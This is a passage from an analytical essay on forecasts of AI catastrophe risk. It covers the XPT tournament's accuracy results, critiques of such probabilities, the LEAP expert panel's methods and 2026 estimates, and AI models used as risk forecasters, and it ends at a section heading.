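The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Taken together, the results favour the experts by closer to a factor of two to four than to the factor of about 65 that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them would be valid only if the results were independent, but the same improvements in language models lie behind all four. Someone who underestimated those improvements would have been wrong about every result.

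The experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts could partly reflect specialists' usual optimism about their own subject.

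AI progress also sometimes falls short of forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters predicted scores of close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but the best scores were around 80%.

### Accuracy and worry

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both were far more accurate than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

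However, individual participants did not beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, the institute found only weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend. It points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change does well on such questions. That method would also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero every year, and it would score perfectly until one occurred.

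The institute then compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With at most 169 people, chance could hide a true correlation of 0.1. More importantly, worried and unworried participants had mostly made similar short-run forecasts. Karger described an analysis comparing the thirds of participants most and least worried about AI, which found few short-run questions on which their medians differed much. If two people both give an event a 10% chance, its outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100. A year before the results came out, Karger had predicted they would be "muddled", and called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of answers to settle the matter.

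### From capabilities to catastrophe

Since superforecasters underestimated AI, it is tempting to conclude that their 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was too low. That doesn't follow without a further premise about how capabilities lead to catastrophe. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the estimate is a product:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{advanced AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{advanced AI})$$

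The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, gave advanced AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If the typical XPT superforecaster agreed, becoming certain of its arrival would raise their forecast of AI catastrophe only from 2.13% to about 2.4% (2.13/0.9).

Earlier arrival would also leave more years for something to go wrong. Suppose a superforecaster who had expected advanced AI in 2060 now expects it in 2035, and thinks the yearly risk after that is constant. The risk by 2100 then covers 65 years instead of 40:

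$$1 - (1 - 0.0213)^{65/40} \approx 3.4\%$$

That is still less than a third of the AI experts' 12%.

To conclude much more about risk, one has to assume that fast progress makes AI more dangerous when it arrives, perhaps because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. Many experts seem to believe this. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's estimate was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. Alternatively, one could assume that people who misjudge technical progress also misjudge how quickly society will hand over control to machines. The XPT results don't test either assumption. They count against the sceptics' argument that scaling would soon stop working, but not against their points about regulation or the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

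### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argued that nobody has a sound method for producing these probabilities, whether high or low. They accept forecasting existential risk as an academic activity, but think governments should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to a sceptic.

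They see three possible justifications for such forecasts. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, but no past cases resemble human extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and a record of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely even within one group. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Their written explanations mostly contained speculation, without quantitative models.

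Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, however good, can't show whether they overestimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one had the higher logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

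The problem is smaller if both forecasters answer the same questions, because most of the luck then cancels out. With a floor of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the better forecaster's average advantage per question on the logarithmic score is about $\varepsilon^2/4$, and its standard deviation is about $\varepsilon/2$. The number of questions needed is then roughly

$$N \approx \left(1.645 \times \frac{\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon^2/4}\right)^2 \approx 108{,}000$$

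Only about 1,100 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so organisers who could identify such events in advance could in principle detect the error with about that many questions. The objection still holds in practice, because the XPT has 38 answers so far and few of them can provide much evidence about one-in-a-thousand risks.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Karger's experience of recruiting for the XPT partly supports them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. But he also thought some of the most worried experts might have stayed away because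 they were too busy working on the dangers.

Their argument about scoring is less convincing. The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so they say an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of their range. In a note, they give the more accurate answer, the mean. If a forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%, the mean is about 2.1%. That is far above the 0.1% the forecaster considers most likely, but it is also the probability the forecaster ought to use when weighing costs against benefits. Participants also gave most of the XPT's published risk estimates without any reward for accuracy, so this incentive can't have inflated those estimates.

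The essay leaves out reasons why the estimates might be too low, on the grounds that people who want restrictions have to make their case first. That is a view about the burden of proof, and it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Grossi (2025) also argues that deep uncertainty affects any estimate of AI doom, including uncertainty about which outcomes are possible. Yet he concludes that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should put the risk higher than they might at first think. In a related comment, a reader of the 2024 essay asked how it could confidently claim that restricting AI would increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk.

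When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in October 2026, they wrote that current estimates were no more rigorous and still didn't come from a "validated model or method". They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's LEAP panel.

### The forecasters' reply

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a Metaculus product manager who had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, responds to the 2024 essay by arguing that forecasts can be useful without a clear set of past cases. It gives the example of a question Metaculus asked in December 2021 about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Within days, a hundred forecasters had put the chance at 34%. The forecast was 45% in late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on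 24 February. The example is good, but it is a single success chosen afterwards, and invasions have many historical precedents.

The post also recommends looking at who has been right about AI so far, since people who keep being surprised by AI may deserve less trust when they dismiss it. By this standard, the XPT gives a reason to trust experts over superforecasters about AI capabilities, because the experts did as well overall and were less wrong about AI. The result also undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that if one had to use either group's risk estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because past research had found domain experts less accurate. Metaculus's combined forecasts on AI have also been criticized as little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus responded by reporting that they clearly beat naive baselines.

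Another advantage of probabilities is that anyone can check them for consistency. The Metaculus post happens to provide a case. It imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those numbers can't all be right. The attack scenario alone contributes

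$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000, ten times the total risk this person claims to see. With words like "very unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake. But passing such a check doesn't make an estimate accurate, because 0.01% and 50% can each belong to a perfectly consistent set of beliefs.

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used to reward people for predicting other people's forecasts, has a similar limit. Karger described an experiment on short-range questions with 1,500 members of the public. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such results but doubt they apply to AI risk, where extra effort may not make forecasts more accurate.

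The accuracy study supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the main point. It was the best opportunity so far to show that good short-run forecasters agree about the long-run risk, and they didn't. The study supported neither the 2.13% estimate nor the 12% estimate, but it also gave no reason to prefer a lower number. The participants were much more accurate than the public, which shows that they had real skill at the questions that could be checked.

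The post also defends repeated surveys, because changes in a group's estimates can show how its members interpret new evidence, even if the original estimates were inaccurate. This only works if people answer afresh each time. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the published XPT medians may anchor later estimates, pulling them closer together without any new evidence. Those medians had been public for almost three years when the institute asked about AI catastrophe again in 2026.

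More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the experts will again have been less wrong about capabilities, but judging the catastrophe estimates will still require an assumption about what such systems would do.

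## A panel that asks the same people again, 2025 to 2026

Apart from a few follow-up questions, the XPT stopped recording its participants' views in October 2022. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people roughly once a month and should run for at least three years. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time, about how important AI will be by 2040. Experts and superforecasters both gave higher answers than they had nine months earlier, and superforecasters' answers rose more. The question did not cover AI's dangers.

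### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, tried to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They invited highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, leading economists, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. In total, 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

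Each survey, or "wave", contains five or six forecasting questions, each with background information and rules for deciding the answer. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000. The organisers pay extra for accurate forecasts and good written explanations.

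Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as a follow-up to the XPT. Its participants don't work in teams or debate, because debate had done little to settle disagreements in the XPT. They also have to answer all or nearly all of the questions, which avoids the gaps in the XPT's shorter-term forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the surveys slightly less often than planned. It closed the ninth on 10 June 2026, about a year after it opened the first.

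### What a panel adds

When AI Impacts compares two of its surveys, part of any difference comes from which researchers happened to answer each time. A panel removes much of that noise by asking the same people each time. If someone tends to give high estimates, that tendency cancels out when an analyst subtracts their first answer from their second.

Suppose $n$ people answer each time, the standard deviation of their answers is $\sigma$, and the correlation between a person's first and second answers is $\rho$. The variance of the estimated change in the mean is

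$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} \text{ for separate samples}, \qquad \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n} \text{ for a panel}$$

If people mostly stick to their views, $\rho$ might be 0.8. The panel's variance is then $0.4\sigma^2/n$, a fifth of the variance for separate samples. A panel of 200 people would measure a change as precisely as two separate surveys of 1,000 people each.

Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and 250 people answer each time. Chance would typically move the difference between two separate surveys by 2.2 points, but the change in a panel by only one point. In the AI Impacts surveys, the mean for disempowerment from "future AI advances" rose by 2.1 points between 2023 and 2024. A rise of that size could easily be due to chance with separate samples of 250, but in a panel of 250 it would be fairly good evidence that people had changed their minds.

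A panel measures change more precisely than separate samples only if each person's answers are positively correlated across waves. If people have no settled view and make up a new small probability each time, $\rho$ is close to zero and the panel has almost no advantage. A panel is also no better at measuring the level of opinion in a single wave, and averaging two waves improves its estimate less because the second wave adds no new people. With $\rho = 0.8$, the variance of that average is $0.9\sigma^2/n$ for a panel and $0.5\sigma^2/n$ for separate samples.

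A panel can also reveal changes of mind in opposite directions, which would cancel out in the AI Impacts surveys.

### What goes wrong in panels

These formulas cover only random error. Panels have other problems, and a larger sample does not fix them.

Dropout is the most familiar problem with surveying the same people again. The number of experts completing a LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. (LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts. A 23% fall to that number would imply about 360 in the first wave, more than the 339 who completed any of the first three, so the two documents must count respondents differently.) If sceptics tire of questions about AI and leave, the panel's average rises. Analysts can avoid this by comparing only people who answered both times, but the result describes only the people who stayed.

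Taking part can also change people's views. An expert who completed the first eight LEAP surveys at the usual pace would have spent nearly six hours on them, and a superforecaster about 12. Panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's after the organisers publish the results, and will later see how accurate their own were. Murphy and colleagues want to know whether this feedback improves forecasts. If it does, the panelists will become less typical of experts who have never taken part. Feedback also makes convergence harder to interpret, because superforecasters who see that experts gave higher numbers may raise their own forecasts without learning anything new about AI.

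By 2028, a panel recruited in 2025 will also contain few of the researchers who became prominent after it was formed, unless the organisers add them. AI Impacts includes such people by drawing up a new list of authors for each survey. Adding a new group to LEAP would help with this problem and the previous one. If newcomers and long-standing members answered the same question differently, the organisers would know that the panel no longer represented the field.

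Finally, any bias in the original recruitment stays in the panel. About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the organisers' main lists, or 7%, had completed a survey. That is lower than AI Impacts' 10% response rate in 2024, though joining LEAP was a much bigger commitment. The rest of LEAP's 339 respondents apparently joined through recommendations or a magazine's list of influential people in AI.

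The people who joined differed from those who didn't. Among respondents to the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. The organisers correct for this with *raking*, which adjusts how much each person's answers count until the panel matches the invited group on traits such as age, region and employer. Weighting brought the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and the share at leading AI companies to 16%, and hardly changed the main results.

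This is reassuring about forecasts of AI's progress and adoption, which those waves covered, but less so about forecasts of catastrophe. People with ties to effective altruism may agree with their colleagues about benchmark scores and still be far more worried about extinction. Weighting also can't correct for traits nobody recorded.

A constant bias would matter less for measuring change. If the panel's estimates were always three points too high, subtracting one wave from another would remove the error. The measured change would still be biased if the people who joined the panel reacted more strongly to news about AI than the people who declined.

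LEAP's experts also differ from the XPT's. Fewer of them have ties to effective altruism, even though LEAP counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties. Less than a quarter of LEAP's experts are computer scientists, and a fifth are economists. A difference between the two groups' estimates could therefore be due to their different makeup, even though the same institute surveyed both.

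### The question LEAP repeated

In the first wave, between June and August 2025, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities from the second round:

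| Level | Description | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | At most a technology of the decade | Credit cards (Level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

(The first row is what remains after subtracting the other three from 100%.)

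To get one number per person, the institute multiplies each level by its probability and adds the results. Someone who gives 20% to Level 7, 50% to Level 8 and 30% to Level 9 has an expected level of 1.4 + 4 + 2.7 = 8.1. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the averages rose:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
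| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "decade" to "century". The average superforecaster moved the equivalent of 39 points. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

Most participants moved much less than a full level. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more than that. A survey that asked different people each time would have shown the small overall rise, but not these large individual revisions in both directions.

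These shares also allow a rough check on the role of chance. If individual changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 levels. The panel began with about 60 superforecasters, so at least 200 of the 264 people must have been experts. Chance would typically move the experts' average by about 0.06 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.12 or a little more. Both groups' rises are about three times what chance would typically produce, so they are probably real. The evidence that the two groups converged is weaker, because superforecasters moved 0.19 levels further than experts and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.13.

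Dropout could also affect the result. The first three waves included 399 experts and superforecasters, so about a third of them are missing from the comparison, though some may never have answered the first wave. If a third of the experts are missing, the average among those missing would need to have fallen by 0.40 to cancel the rise among the others. That would be a large fall, so some increase among experts seems likely even allowing for dropout.

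Taking part in the panel may have caused some of the convergence, if it is real. The institute published the first round of results in November 2025, more than five months before it repeated the question, so superforecasters could see that experts expected a larger impact. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups were already close on most other questions in the first three waves, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress.

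AI progress is another likely reason for the increase. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the advance was smaller than it looked, because GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems and earlier models, which had solved only one each, had together solved three. Even so, GPT-5.2 had reached the score forecast for 2030 within months, which would give panelists a reason to expect more from AI in general.

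The institute describes the new answers as closer to a "technology of the millennium", but most of the added probability went to the level below, "technology of the century". In 2025, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century and a 32% chance that it would be at least one of the millennium. By 2026, these had risen to 70% and 35%. These figures include everyone who answered in each wave, so changes in membership may have affected them. Among returning experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 (38%) and "technology of the century" in 2026 (43%).

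The scale ranks technologies by how much they change society, for better or worse, so these results don't show that panelists became more worried. An AI could reach Level 9 or 10 by curing most diseases or by wiping out humanity. Superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's importance the most, but in the same 2026 survey, 69.8% of them expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

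But the result bears on the XPT's older dispute about catastrophe, much of which Karger traced to different expectations of AI's economic effects. If superforecasters now expect nearly as large an impact as experts do, one reason for their lower estimates of catastrophe has weakened, though they could still believe that societies will cope with very large changes. LEAP asked about catastrophe directly in its next wave.

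### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Another question from LEAP's first wave led to a dispute over what the answers meant. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and the survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match in 2030. When the institute published the results on 10 November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, although the experts had been forecasting how a future vote would divide.

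Yarrow Bouchard found the error and, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), compared the question to predicting an election. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. One of the report's authors at first defended describing the answers as probabilities. Another forum writer, who writes as titotal, then took up the argument with the institute. By 2 December, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

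The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with examples much like this one. Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, they expect 85% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, they expect 20% to call it rapid anyway. The share they should forecast is

$$0.23 \times 85\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 35\%$$

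LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is this average. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. The same opinion about AI can therefore lead to an answer of 23%, 35% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule. Under the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% to the actual question would see less than a 5% chance of rapid progress.

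It is impossible to tell from the answers how many panelists worked it out this way. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. If most panelists just gave the chance of rapid progress, the original report was closer to the truth than the corrected one.

The institute chose this awkward question because people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, but the organisers can count the panel's votes and pay whoever predicted them best. Karger also argued that the format separates a stubborn expert's own view from what they expect their peers to say. He thought the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the other findings could stand, but recommended asking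 people directly for the chance of each scenario and adding a separate question that the organisers can score.

The correction did not address Bouchard's second objection. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI completes about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panelists had no option for less progress than that, which may have raised their expectations of AI. The report's author replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

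The dispute also creates a problem if the question is asked again. A panelist who gave the chance of rapid progress in 2025 might read about the mistake and forecast the share of votes instead next time. In the example above, that person's answer would rise from 23% to 35% even though their expectations of AI hadn't changed.

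## The catastrophe question asked again in 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, nearly four years after the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists about AI catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 5%, less than half the 12% that the XPT's AI experts had given. The median superforecaster gave 2.4%, slightly more than in 2022. The two groups' medians are much closer than in 2022, but the experts in the two studies were different people.

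### The wording and the figures

The XPT and LEAP used the same deadlines and the same threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the 2026 version as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which forecasters can interpret differently. Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article, quotes a participant who thought deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. Someone who doesn't count such cases will give a lower estimate. But the superforecasters' median on the same question did not fall, so a stricter reading is unlikely to explain the experts' lower figure.

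How the forecasts were collected changed more than the question did. XPT participants gave their final forecasts after months of debate, while LEAP's panelists answered without debating, in a survey that also covered cybercrime and authoritarian government.

| AI catastrophe by | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Ratio, 2022 | Ratio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
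| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 35 | 3 |
| 2050 | 5% | 2% | 0.73% | 0.88% | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 2100 | 12% | 5% | 2.13% | 2.4% | 5.6 | 2.1 |

(The superforecasters' 2026 medians come from Insider.gr. Its figures for experts match those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).)

For 2100, the gap between the expert and superforecaster medians shrank from almost ten percentage points (12% against 2.13%) to 2.6, mostly because the expert median fell. That fall alone would have reduced the ratio between the medians from 5.6 to 2.3, whereas the superforecasters' small rise alone would have reduced it only to 5. The superforecasters' rise is also too small to interpret. In the XPT, leaving out ten superforecasters cut their median for extinction by about 40%, so a rise of 13% could easily come from a change in membership.

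### Whether the experts changed their minds

The XPT's 30 AI experts applied to a tournament about threats to humanity, while LEAP's organisers looked for people policymakers might consult. In LEAP's second wave, 35% of the experts worked at policy think tanks and 22% were economists. The published medians don't show how anyone who took part in both studies answered each time, so the evidence about the effect of this change in membership is indirect.

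LEAP's experts also gave a lower median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, at 10% compared with 20% for the XPT's experts. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 8% in 2022 and 5% in 2026 for everything else. This calculation is rough, because medians can't be subtracted exactly and the 20% includes forecasts from XPT experts on subjects other than AI. Still, it's hard to think of good news since 2022 that would make nuclear war and pandemics look so much less likely. A simpler explanation is that LEAP recruited people who are less pessimistic in general.

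Most other groups didn't become less worried over the same years, either. The median on AI Impacts' main disempowerment question was 5% in 2022 and 10% in 2024. LEAP's experts raised their forecasts of AI's importance between 2025 and 2026. Among the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median did fall, but only from 25% to 20%. A similar proportional fall would have taken the XPT experts from 12% to about 10%.

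A change in membership could explain the whole drop, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 46% of LEAP's experts held views like those of the XPT's AI experts, whose median was 12%, and the other 54% held views like those of superforecasters, whose median was 2.4%. If answers vary about equally within each group, the combined median is 5%. Such a mixture is plausible for a panel with so many economists and policy researchers.

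Chance may also have contributed, because a median from 30 people who disagree so much is imprecise. The middle half of the XPT AI experts' answers on extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%. If their catastrophe estimates were equally spread out, another 30 people from the same pool could easily have had a median between about 4% and 30%.

The lower expert median therefore suggests that the XPT's 12% was never a good estimate of what AI experts in general believed, and that the gap between experts and superforecasters depends heavily on which experts are asked. It is poor evidence that AI experts became less worried.

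### The years to 2030

The estimates for 2030 need an adjustment, because a forecaster in 2026 had much less time left for a catastrophe to happen. From the end of the XPT to the end of 2030 was about 8.2 years. From the end of the LEAP survey it was about 4.6. If the risk is the same every year, a probability $P$ over $T$ years implies a yearly rate of

$$r = 1-(1-P)^{1/T}$$

| Group | Yearly rate, 2022 | Yearly rate, 2026 | Change |
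|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.022% | 18 times |
| Experts | 0.043% | 0.066% | 1.5 times |

The superforecasters' estimate rose tenfold, while the yearly rate it implies rose about eighteenfold. The larger figure probably overstates the change, because few people in 2022 can have thought that AI was as dangerous that year as it would be in 2030. A superforecaster who had placed all the risk after June 2026 would still have given 0.01% in 2026 if nothing had changed their mind, so in that case the rise would be tenfold. The true increase for the remaining years is between 10 and 18 times.

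This is the clearest rise in concern among the superforecasters, but going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both are round answers of the sort people choose when they mean "very unlikely". Small probabilities are hard to elicit, which matters more here than for the estimates about 2100.

The same adjustment turns the experts' slight fall into a rise, because their estimate for 2030 fell slightly but the implied yearly rate rose by half. LEAP's experts may also have become more worried about the near future than their median suggests. If they were a less worried group by the same factor at every date, their expected 2030 estimate would be about 0.15%, but they gave twice that for a much shorter period.

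### Slow and rapid progress

The panelists also estimated the risk under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
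| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates differ fivefold between slow and rapid progress, which is more than they differ between experts and superforecasters. Two people who agree about what makes AI dangerous could give 2% and 10% just because they expect different rates of progress.

However, different expectations about the pace of AI progress don't seem to explain the remaining gap between the two groups. Insider.gr reports that both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress by 2030. That would put the superforecasters near 5% by 2100, still about half the experts' 10%.

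Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that rapid progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill 10% of humanity. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, an American order cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but it did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

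With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% under slow progress. The institute calculated this share for each expert before taking the median. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in nearly every route to catastrophe, including pathogens and war. Their estimates therefore depend on how much AI has to contribute to a catastrophe before it counts as the cause.

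### Smaller disasters

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller-scale harm. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

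Superforecasters therefore also expect AI to cause serious harm, but they think a catastrophe is less likely to follow than experts do. Any AI catastrophe would also count as a harm event, so dividing the catastrophe estimate by the harm estimate gives the chance of a catastrophe if at least one harm event occurs by 2050. That chance is about one in 30 for experts (2/62) and about one in 80 for superforecasters (0.88/70).

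Questions about smaller events will also be answered sooner. Both groups gave even odds that the first such event, if one happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. Multiplying by their overall estimates gives about a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. An early event would show that AI can cause serious harm, but not whether one in 30 or one in 80 is the better estimate.

### AI models as forecasters

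In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes risk forecasts made by AI models. AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. On 10 September, their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

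These figures are higher than those of LEAP's experts at every deadline. Adding them to the human series would wrongly suggest that estimates jumped over the summer, when no human panelist had revised anything. The models also answered after the July attack on Hugging Face and the panelists before it, so the comparison can't separate any effect of the attack from the effect of asking models instead of people.

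The models' answers may not be independent of earlier human forecasts, either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model runs its own web searches before forecasting. Their medians are close to the XPT AI experts' 0.35%, 5% and 12%, and their 19% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is close to the XPT experts' 20%. This could be a coincidence, but the XPT results had been online for three years and could have been in the models' training data or search results.

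Replacing a single model can also shift the median of four forecasts considerably. For 2050, the lowest forecast was Opus 5's 1.5% and the highest was GPT-6 Astra's 7.5%. If the other two were both 6%, replacing one of those models with one that forecasts 2% would lower the median from 6% to 4%. Such replacements will be common, because the institute selects whichever eligible models score highest on a general index of AI ability. Harford (2026) reported a figure below 5% in *The problem with P(doom)* only weeks after the launch. The fall might reflect a new model, changed forecasts from the same models, or both. The institute publishes each model's forecasts separately, so readers can check.

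The reason to take the models seriously is their performance on shorter-range questions. In July 2026, one reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the difference was too small to detect statistically, and adds that AI forecasters are still sometimes overconfident or make mistakes with probability. Neither the models nor superforecasters have a record on events like human extinction.

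AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. When each model's forecast assumed that AI ability would reach the upper part of its expected range by March 2027, the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%. These forecasts deserve more caution because Institute staff told Alexander that AI systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

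AIRO can ask the same long list of questions every week, which LEAP can't. Harford points out that AIRO covers losses small enough for people to observe, and that these might reveal something about the larger risks. The weekly figures will be most useful for measuring change when the institute keeps the models the same, so that new information is the main difference between weeks.

### The MIT study

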